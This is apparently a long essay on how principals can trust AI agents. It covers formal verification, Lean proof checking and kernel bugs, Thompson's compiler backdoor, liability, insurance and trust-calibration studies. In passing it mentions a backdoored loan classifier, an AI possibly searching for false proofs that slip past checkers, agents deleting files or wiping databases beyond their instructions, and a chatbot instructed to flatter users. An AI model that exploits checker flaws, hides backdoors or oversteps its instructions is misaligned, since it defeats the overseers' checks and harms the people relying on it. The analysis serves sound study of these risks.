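Competitors and outside groups, including an aerospace company, proposed these tasks. A tool earned no points for a task if it ran out of time. Even the largest of these networks is small by current standards. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve experiment, has about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16.

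Besides size, another obstacle is stating the property to be proved. A formula for "no pixel changes by more than 1/255" is easy to write, but nobody has one for "recommends an honest shop". The properties people can state are also weaker than they may sound. The two vision transformers label only about six pictures in ten correctly, so a proof that a label is stable doesn't show that it is right.

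Such a proof can still rule out some things that testing cannot. The undetectable backdoor in the loan classifier is triggered by a slight change to an application. If a tool proves that no change below a certain size can alter the decision on one application, then no one can alter it with a change that small, even with the secret key. If the tool runs out of time, the client learns nothing. The backdoor theorems suggest that this would usually happen with a backdoored classifier, since no efficient tool could reliably find a small change that alters the decision.

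The client also has to trust the tool. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds based on samples, which don't prove it. The runner-up, vibecheck, was built with Claude Code in two months.

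### Adding a model of the world

A shopping agent deals with shops and banks, so a useful proof about its behaviour has to account for things outside the agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

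The drone task in the competition is a small-scale version of this. One small network controls the drone, and another, trained to imitate the drone's physics, serves as the world model. The designers also supply a function V that works like energy, and the verifier tries to prove that V falls at every step from every state in a certain region. If the proof succeeds, the simulated drone must settle down. The real drone could still crash because of something the world model leaves out, such as a gust of wind.

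Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm. For example, the rule "never pay a fake shop" depends on what a shop's owner intends, which a formula about web pages can't capture. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can be narrow and cautious instead of covering every harm. The principal could require the agent to pay only shops on an approved list. A short program can enforce that rule, and a verifier can prove that it does. Somebody still has to decide which shops belong on the list, which involves the original difficulty of telling whether a shop is fake.

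Critics also doubt that a world model can be accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that living things and societies are too complicated to model that accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models will be imperfect. They suggest using models that represent their own uncertainty, and a monitor that switches control to a simpler, safer system when events depart from the model's predictions.

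These are sensible precautions, but they leave part of the risk outside the proof. Let ε be the chance of harm that the verifier has proved under the model, and δ the chance that the model leaves out something important. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in 100, the principal can be sure only that the failure rate is below about one in 100. The agent that could wipe a database needed a failure rate below about one in 100,000, so δ would have to be below that too. No proof within the model can establish δ, so it has to be estimated from experience with the model, which brings back the problem of counting clean trials.

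Work since 2024 has produced useful parts of this framework, mostly for narrow systems. The British agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme led by Dalrymple. The competition adopted a new format in 2026 that can express properties of several networks at once. Amazon uses the proof language Lean to verify Cedar, its own language for access rules. According to Lean's website, the developers prove security properties of a model of the software, then test whether the real software behaves like the model. Assurance about the real software therefore depends on testing as well as proof. These methods are still far from being able to verify a general-purpose agent.

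### Proving the output instead

A principal often doesn't need a guarantee about the agent. If the agent's job is to produce something a computer can check, the principal can check it and ignore the agent's motives, record and maker.

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably miss a subtle mistake.

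Nobody has to read a proof written in Lean to verify it, because a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or why. An agent that recognises this check can pass it only by supplying a valid proof or finding a flaw in the checking, not by behaving well just while it is being checked.

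The proof passed within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for full confidence:

- experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement;
- several checkers accepted the proof.

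The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the logical steps, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo gave the same result. Five days after the release, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers also accepted it.

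Formal proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most purposes. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A principal can now reasonably ask an agent for a proof along with its work, where one is possible.

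The Riemann proof is not evidence that Claude is honest, because a model that lied about everything else could have found the same proof, and mathematicians would have had the same reason to accept it.

### What remains in the trusted base

Someone who accepts the proof still has to trust the checker and the axioms, and trust that the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean.

Proof checkers have accepted a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. It contained an invalid expression in a place the kernel didn't check, and the expression was one that the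 old nanoda wrongly accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, says his team pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

If two checkers each missed one false proof in 1,000, and their faults were unrelated, both would miss only about one in a million. But that figure applies to accidental mistakes, and an AI can search for the rare false proof that both will accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen an earlier report of the bug in nanoda.

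Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questions the value of second checkers because its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this by reporting that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean split up text that made it display a nonsensical proof as correct. This is a reason to check an exported proof separately instead of relying on the tick on the screen.

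The axioms are easier to inspect. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This needed checking because a Lean file can add axioms, even the theorem it is supposed to prove, and the kernel will then accept the theorem. Hales cites a 1997 result that translates between a logic like Lean's and set theory with some extra assumptions, so a mathematician who already trusts such a set theory has little extra reason to doubt the logic. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

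### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

A computer can't settle whether a formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is written as a claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous.

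A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean came close to a mistake of the first kind. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from certain known exceptions. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version takes an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that their first formal statement didn't exclude this point until two colleagues noticed the omission. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false even if the hypothesis is true. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that the value is about −0.977, so the omission would have done no harm.

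The statements for the whole release take only about 20 lines, which experts can read closely. But according to Xena, the statement of the recently formalised classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions. Xena also found that about 38 of the 290 formalisations that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers don't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

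A valid formal proof doesn't show that the written explanation accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. Asked to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues also found smaller mismatches between the written argument and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They don't dispute that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

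### Thompson's compiler

Even a perfect kernel depends on other software. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns human-written code into machine instructions.

1. Thompson changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way in.
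2. He changes it again so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes.
3. He compiles this version, then deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code now will find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the existing compiler puts the backdoor back in. Reading the source is therefore not enough, because the reader also relies on the compiler that turned it into a running program. A second tool can check the compiler, but then the reader relies on that tool.

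Lean's developers have greatly reduced this problem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) introduced con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two aren't fully independent. A compiler fault could also make con-leche unreliable, so the developers translated it into Rust, which uses a different compiler that is very unlikely to have the same fault. David Wheeler used a similar idea against Thompson's attack in 2009, by recompiling a suspect compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results.

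Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under heavy human supervision, so one of the checkers that accepted the theorem was written by the same AI that proved it. Someone who distrusts Claude can disregard that checker's result, because the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the theorem.

Some kinds of trust are better justified than others, even if Thompson's argument is right. A mathematician without a proof checker would have to believe 17 million lines from a single source. If several checkers are used, a false proof would have to pass programs that different people wrote in different languages, and that others use for unrelated work and try hard to break.

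### Which tasks allow a proof?

An agent can prove its output correct when people can state the requirement exactly and the computer has access to everything the requirement refers to. Much software meets both conditions. Suppose an agent writes a program to enforce the 80-euro cap. The program keeps a counter of money spent and approves a payment only if the counter would stay at or below 80. The proof is that the counter starts at zero and no approved payment can take it above 80, so it never exceeds 80.

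But suppose that the program also accepts negative payments, meant for refunds. A dishonest agent could enter a refund of 1,000 euros that never arrives, which takes the counter to −1,000, and then pay 1,080 euros to an accomplice. The counter stands at 80 and the proof is still valid, but the principal has lost 1,080 euros. A better specification would limit the money that actually leaves the account, but then the proof would depend on the bank's records being right.

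| Task | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | the formal statement follows from the axioms | whether the statement is the intended one |
| Write software | the program meets its specification for every input | whether the specification covers what matters |
| Plan deliveries | the plan meets every deadline, given the travel times | whether the travel times are right |
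| Summarise emails | every quotation appears in the originals | whether the summary is fair or omits something important |
| Choose a shop | the price is under the limit and the shop is on the list | whether the shop will send the laptop |

Proof helps least with the last two tasks, because fairness is hard to define and the shop's behaviour lies in the future. Suppose a shopping agent fails in 5 of 100 purchases, once by overspending and four times by paying a fake shop that looks genuine. A verified spending limit would prevent the overspending, raising p from 0.95 to 0.96. The uncapped laptop purchase requires a p of 0.98, so the principal would still need other evidence about the shops.

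## What do relationships, law and liability contribute?

Even with a verified spending limit, the shopping agent would pay fake shops in 4 purchases out of 100. Nobody can prove that it will stop doing so, but its maker has a reason to fix the problem if they must refund each 980-euro loss or fear losing the customer.

Social trust rests on people's reasons to behave well, which come from three sources. In a *personal relationship*, people treat each other well because they care about each other or want the relationship to continue. *Shared institutions*, such as courts, professions and safety rules, let strangers rely on each other. *Penalties* leave people worse off if they behave badly. All three developed among people, so a principal has to ask whether they work on an AI agent or only on the people behind it.

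### Can a machine betray anyone?

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier separates trust from reliance. We rely on people when we count on their habits, fears or self-interest, but we trust them when we depend on their good will, and only then can they betray us. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper to guard his food against poisoners because he wants to protect his profits, and also trust him not to want them harmed.

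*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that somebody will do something. The affective account adds good will, and the normative account adds a commitment for which the trusted party can be held responsible. Ryan thinks AI satisfies only the rational account, which he regards as describing reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling an AI system trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

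*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who sets an even higher standard. He holds that someone who trusts a person can't distrust him in any respect. By that standard, people who would leave their cat but not their car with a neighbour rely on him but don't trust him.

Baier's less strict account treats trust as letting someone look after a particular thing, usually with some discretion about how to do it. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kind his intentions. An AI agent that deletes old files when its principal asked for a list of them also oversteps what it was entrusted to do, whether or not it has intentions.

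Other philosophers think good will is the wrong test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that we seem to trust strangers without presuming they have good will towards us. Another is that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's alternative, which is that trust requires a commitment. Suppose you reliably bring too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers. If you finish it yourself one day, the colleague has no right to feel betrayed, because you never committed to sharing.

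An AI system can't make promises in the ordinary sense, but perhaps it has the commitments that its designers built into it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, find two problems with judging its trustworthiness by those commitments. A cancer detector whose designers gave it no ability to recognise ordinary tumours would keep all its commitments while missing those tumours. A self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

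Simion and Kelp base an AI system's obligations on its function instead. Some functions come from a designer's plan, and others from a history of success, as the heart's function of pumping blood does. On their account, a system can be trustworthy without a will if it is strongly disposed to do what its functions require. The philosopher J. Adam Carter doubts that something without consciousness or intentions can have obligations at all. Commercial products raise another difficulty, because their design function can conflict with what buyers want from them. For example, a maker might design a shopping agent to steer buyers towards shops that pay commission.

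A third group places trust in people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "I trust this AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) applies trust to the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding legal system. Each has to meet its own minimum standard, so an accurate model can't make up for a developer that doesn't care what happens to users.

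Song and colleagues also want their account to fit non-Western ideas of trust. The Confucian virtue of *xin* includes keeping one's word, but also judging when one should not. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend should refuse after learning that the friend has committed murder. An AI system that imitated promises would not have this virtue unless it could also judge when not to keep them.

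The dispute doesn't change p, but it affects whom to blame and whose motives to investigate. A buyer who accepts Ryan's view will look into the company that makes the agent, which is sensible even if Ryan is wrong about machines. The dispute also affects whether an AI system can be called honest or dishonest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) connects honesty with trust. On that account, neither word could apply to the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, because people would merely rely on it. Honesty does apply to a system that its makers treat as a proper target of trust, as Anthropic's researchers have proposed for Claude.

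### Whose interests does an assistant include?

In Russell Hardin's theory, I can trust you without relying on your good will if you want our relationship to continue, because you then have a selfish reason to look after my interests. Hardin calls this *encapsulated interest*, because your interests include mine. The Norwegian shipowner had such a reason to repay Hambros if he expected to need the bank again.

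The maker of a shopping agent wants to keep its customers, though it is unclear whether the agent itself values a relationship with anyone. Suppose the maker expects to earn 1,500 euros in fees from each customer over the years, and a shop offers it 30 euros for every buyer the agent steers to an overpriced laptop. Customers who notice will leave. If one in ten notices, steering costs the maker an average of 150 euros per buyer in lost fees, so it has good reason to refuse. If only one in 100 notices, the average loss is 15 euros, and the maker profits by accepting the offer.

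Encapsulated interest therefore gives little protection against harm that the customer can't see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this objection with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He would be trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women wouldn't think so if they knew his motive. An AI company could similarly keep its users satisfied while secretly selling what it learns about them.

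The company may also value another relationship more than the one it has with the user. If advertisers pay for a free assistant, the company has a strong interest in pleasing the advertisers and needs to please users only enough to keep them. Even a paying customer has little influence if leaving would mean losing years of saved preferences and records.

### Friends and services

Schneier thinks AI will make it harder to notice whose interests a product serves. He calls many internet services "double agents" because people treat them as working for the user when they also secretly work for their owners. An AI assistant will know more about its user and talk like a friend. When it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best deal or paid the assistant's owner a kickback.

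Schneier argues that people mistake services for friends, confusing what he calls social trust with interpersonal trust. Users can't infer a company's plans from the warm manner it gives its assistant. They may also have to depend on a powerful company's assistant, whether or not they trust it, because they have no real alternative.

He doesn't expect the market to solve this, because companies profit from the confusion. Government regulation already lets people board a plane or buy medicine without investigating the manufacturer, and he wants governments to do the same for AI. His proposals include laws on transparency, security and manipulation, with penalties large enough to change companies' behaviour. He also wants universities, charities or governments to build public models as a counterweight to corporate ones. A public model would have different owners, although governments can misuse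 an assistant too.

Schneier insists that these laws should apply to the people and companies that build and control AI, and he accuses lawmakers of regulating the AI systems instead. That accusation is somewhat unfair in the case of the EU AI Act, which he mentions, because the Act puts its duties on the companies that supply or use the systems. But his principle is sound, because a legal duty can change an AI system's behaviour only if somebody who trains or runs the system responds to it.

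### Trust as a moral relationship

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to treating trustworthiness as a property that a company can design and an official can certify. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build over time. A company can pass every fairness test and publish every required document without giving the people it affects any more say. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust even a system that complies with all the rules.

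Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They want developers to work with communities for years and to record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the system. African respondents in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) describe trust in similar terms. One, a consultant in the law sector, called it "a matter of amity and goodwill" as well as truthfulness. Another expected that a trusted person who fails will explain why and have backups that limit the damage.

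Consultation can improve the contract between people and an AI system. For example, patients at a clinic might want their families involved in a decision, which a developer in another country might never consider. Consultation is weaker evidence about performance, because a team can listen carefully to a community and still build an inaccurate diagnostic tool. A dishonest company could also hold friendly meetings for years if the profit were large enough. But the criticism of compliance is fair where people can't refuse the system, since neither a certificate nor the threat of losing customers gives them much influence over it.

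### When does a penalty deter?

A penalty can protect people whom the company doesn't care about. Let G be what somebody gains by cheating, d the chance of detection, and F the total loss if detected. A party that cares only about money will stay honest if

d × F > G

In the example of the overpriced laptop, G is 30 euros and d is 1 in 100, so F must exceed 3,000 euros. The lost fees account for 1,500 euros of this, so a fine or compensation payment would have to exceed 1,500 euros per steered customer. Better detection could replace the fine. If inspections of the agent's records raised the chance of detection to 1 in 40, the lost fees alone would cost the maker an average of 37.50 euros, which is more than the 30 euros it gains.

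Making a cheat give back the gain is usually not enough to deter cheating. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the legal doctrine of unjust enrichment, under which a court can take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. If an AI maker gains 30 euros from each of 100 customers and has to give it back in only one case, it has little to fear. The doctrine is a stronger deterrent if one case exposes all the others, which is quite possible with AI because a maker that steers thousands of customers does it with the same software.

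In James's model, the temptation to exploit someone's trust depends on personal character as well as incentives. A smaller penalty than the formula implies may therefore be enough to deter managers with scruples. The formula also assumes that cheating is a choice. When an agent pays a fake shop because it misread a page, its owner chose only how much to spend on preventing such mistakes.

### From harm to compensation

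Liability gives the owner a reason to prevent mistakes, provided that the victim can get through four steps:

1. The victim identifies someone who may be legally responsible.
2. The victim shows that this party's fault, or a defect in its product, caused the loss.
3. A court orders payment, or the threat of one leads to a settlement.
4. The responsible party has the money.

If victims got through each step 80 per cent of the time, only about 41 per cent would be paid. A maker that had to refund every loss would spend up to 39 euros a purchase to raise p from 0.95 to 0.99. If it expected to refund only 41 per cent of losses, it would spend up to about 16 euros.

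*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that when an AI agent causes harm, it is often unclear who should answer for it, because the law lacks a way to connect an agent to a legal person in real time. The agent itself can't answer for the harm because it "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. Someone else has to bear the duty, such as the *deployer*, the business that puts the agent to work.

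At the second step, the deployer may object that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Because there are published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible damage, a business should know that this can happen. Courts then weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If vetting a shop takes 5 euros' worth of time and prevents an average loss of 49 euros, a business that skips the check looks negligent.

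The European Union is about to make some claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. A producer is liable for a defect without proof of negligence, even if the defect arose from what the system learned after deployment. If the victim shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence despite a court order, the court presumes the product was defective. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, not purely financial losses. A shopper whose agent sent 980 euros to a fake shop would probably have to rely on other law.

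The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows product-liability claims, but it is unsettled whether an agent's autonomous act counts as a defect. *Agents of Chaos* reports that legal scholars see product liability and unjust enrichment as the main grounds for claims against an AI developer. It also reports that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents. For now, a principal who expects compensation should find out who has promised it in writing.

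### Insurance

A court order is worth little if the defendant can't pay, and insurance can solve that problem. Suppose an insurer covers the 980 euros. To break even, it must charge an average of 49 euros per purchase for an agent with p = 0.95 and 9.80 euros for one with p = 0.99. The first agent saves its principal an average of 19 euros per purchase, which is less than the premium, so it still isn't worth using. The second saves its principal an average of 10 euros per purchase after the premium. The student with 1,000 euros in the bank can now use the second agent without risking nearly all of that money.

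The premium is also evidence about p, because an insurer that overestimates p loses money. But the principal has to check that the policy covers the task.

Insurance can also weaken the owner's reason to be careful, which economists call *moral hazard*. If the premium is 49 euros however good the agent is, its maker saves nothing by improving it. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that insurance settles who pays but doesn't settle who is responsible, and suggests lower premiums for systems with proper safeguards. If the premium fell to 9.80 euros when p rose to 0.99, the maker would again have a financial reason to improve the agent.

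Setting such premiums requires data that insurers mostly lack. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to supply it by turning records of what an agent does, and where, into estimates of likely losses. Losses are also hard to insure because copies of an agent can fail together. An insurer covering 10,000 purchases by agents with p = 0.99 would normally expect about 100 losses, totalling 98,000 euros. If a new fake shop fooled every copy in the same week, the insurer would owe 9.8 million euros.

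Many insurers have reacted by refusing to cover AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them preparing to do so in August. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and warned that most clients hadn't checked their cover. Policies that don't mention AI are also a risk. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found no clear standard and expected such policies to lead to disputes.

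Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but the spread of exclusions supports her main point.

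A few companies have started to sell the missing cover. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then lose money whenever its monitoring failed, which gives customers more reason to trust the monitoring than advertising would. These products are too new for anyone to know how readily the companies will pay claims.

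### Money deposited in advance

A stake is deposited in advance, so the money is already there when something goes wrong. *The Agent Economy* (2026) compares stakes with compulsory insurance and with making a human sponsor liable. It recommends starting with sponsors and gradually shifting to insurance and deposits, partly because liable sponsors would keep tight control of their agents, which limits what the agents can do. A principal who wants the agent to stay within its instructions may consider that an advantage.

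Somebody still has to decide what counts as misconduct. Hu and Rong note that forfeiting deposits only for deliberate wrongdoing leaves carelessness unpunished, while forfeiting them for accidents may deter honest participants. Large deposits also favour rich owners, so Hu and Rong suggest small deposits for minor tasks and larger ones as the possible harm grows.

A deposit also has to cover everything the agent could steal before anyone notices. The maker that deposited 1,200 euros could cheat two buyers on the same afternoon and gain 1,960 euros. Even if it were certain to be caught and lose its deposit, it would be 760 euros ahead.

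### Who feels the penalty?

A fine reduces a company's profits, and its managers can respond by retraining the model, adding checks or withdrawing the product. The model itself has no profits to lose, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) caution in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that AI systems are unlikely to value money as humans do, which makes it hard to study them with games designed for people.

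A model may still react when it reads about a penalty. The simulated sellers in Lei and colleagues' experiment did, but those in Yang and colleagues' mostly didn't, so each model's response to penalties needs to be tested. Hu and Rong hope that repeated penalties will teach agents to be more careful, but somebody has to feed the results of those penalties back into the agent's instructions or training.

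Penalties work best when the owner knows how to prevent the harm but has been unwilling to pay to do so. If a model has a fault that nobody can find, a larger fine will make the owner search harder but may not make the model safer.

Liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the owner can pay. If an agent wipes a database worth 2 million euros once in 10,000 tasks, the average loss is 200 euros per task. But an owner with only 50,000 euros in assets, such as a small start-up, can lose an average of only 5 euros per task, so it has little financial reason to spend more than 5 euros per task on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help by making the start-up pay for the risk in advance, if any insurer were willing to cover it.

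Compensation can pay for rebuilding a database, but it can't revive a patient or make leaked medical records private again. The threat of a penalty may persuade a careful owner to prevent such harm, but it can't stop an agent already causing it. It also doesn't deter an attacker who wants the damage and is willing to forfeit a deposit, or an owner who is already bankrupt. In those cases the principal needs a limit the agent can't exceed, such as a payment cap enforced by the bank.

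## Do people and AI agents respond to the right evidence?

A payment cap at the bank protects even a principal who has never heard of it, but a test result, certificate or proof helps only if the principal notices it, understands it and adjusts how much to rely on the agent. Experiments suggest that people and AI models often fail to do this, though the size of the problem depends on how researchers measure trust.

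### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I can depend on the adviser" on a scale from 1 to 5. They can also observe whether people follow a system's advice, for example by counting how often someone drops their own answer and adopts the system's. Or they can measure distrust by letting participants either pay to check a partner's work or keep the money and risk an error.

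*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers research from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40 per cent of the papers relied on what people reported, 26 per cent on what they did, and 20 per cent on both. The rest were theoretical. Most of the user studies included some risk, but this usually meant points to win or lose. About a fifth paid bonuses for good performance, and only one used a task that was risky in itself, dismantling vehicle batteries. Mehrotra and colleagues share Jacovi and colleagues' doubts about studies where mistakes have no consequences.

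Trust ratings and behaviour can differ because behaviour has causes other than trust. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) note in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* that people may use an AI system because it is convenient, their employer requires it or they have no alternative. Someone who trusts an adviser may also ignore its advice because they already know the answer. In the robo-adviser experiment by Tausch and colleagues, trust ratings explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much money people handed over.

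### A warning that changed opinions

People may also change their opinion of a system without becoming less open to its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

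Some participants saw no warning, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference. Another, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11. But it didn't reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to make amends.

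Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection. The banner lowered trust in performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are so close in size that they are weak evidence that the banner affected trust more than belief. A stronger banner, which added that such flattery harms relationships, provides better evidence of a gap. It lowered both kinds of trust by similar amounts, while its effect on willingness to make amends was almost exactly zero.

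### What surveys can show

Public surveys have the same limitation because they record opinions. Lai and colleagues surveyed 934 people in China through an online panel in December 2025. The respondents' average age was 29 and two-thirds had a degree, so the sample doesn't represent the whole country. The answers fell into three groups: trust in what the AI can do, trust in how it responds to the user, and trust based on explanations and sources that the user can check.

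People who used AI more often, and who knew more about it, trusted it more. The survey can't show whether use leads to trust or the reverse. In separate interviews at a high school, students and teachers also raised privacy, accountability and how much was at stake, which the final ten questions don't cover. Lai and colleagues also cite a nationally representative study that found "vigilant trust" in China, meaning people expect good things of AI while staying aware of its risks.

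None of this shows whether the public trusts AI too much or too little. An opinion about AI in general doesn't refer to any particular system or task, so there is no reliability to compare it with.

### Calibration

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when people's reliance on a system matches its reliability. Matching the overall rates doesn't ensure good decisions. Suppose a shopping agent recommends 100 shops, of which 90 are genuine and 10 are fake. A shopper who accepts 90 of them at random relies on the agent exactly as often as it is right, but correctly accepts or rejects only 82 shops on average. Accepting every recommendation would get 90 right. A shopper who can spot some of the fakes, and accepts 85 genuine shops and 2 fake ones, gets 93 right.

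Many studies therefore count the cases in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice. This treats rejecting good advice and following bad advice as equally serious errors, which they seldom are, so a useful measure of calibration also has to include the stakes. In the uncapped laptop purchase, buying from a genuine shop saves 20 euros and buying from a fake one loses 980, so the shopper with 93 correct choices ends up 260 euros worse off. A shopper who rejects every recommendation makes only 10 correct choices but loses nothing. With the loss capped at 80 euros, the same 93 correct choices leave the shopper 1,540 euros better off.

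Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track how well people's trust in a chatbot matched its trustworthiness while they used it. Their prototype estimates the user's trust mainly from whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers. It estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness from evidence that an observer enters. If the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, the prototype warns the user and adjusts the chatbot's instructions.

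Fifteen sessions exposed problems with the design. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score, which may be a poor measure of performance on the task at hand. The designers also intended the prototype to react sooner when the stakes were higher, but it didn't. Because it treats acceptance as trust, it can't distinguish a user who trusts an answer from one who is in a hurry.

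### The robo-adviser experiment

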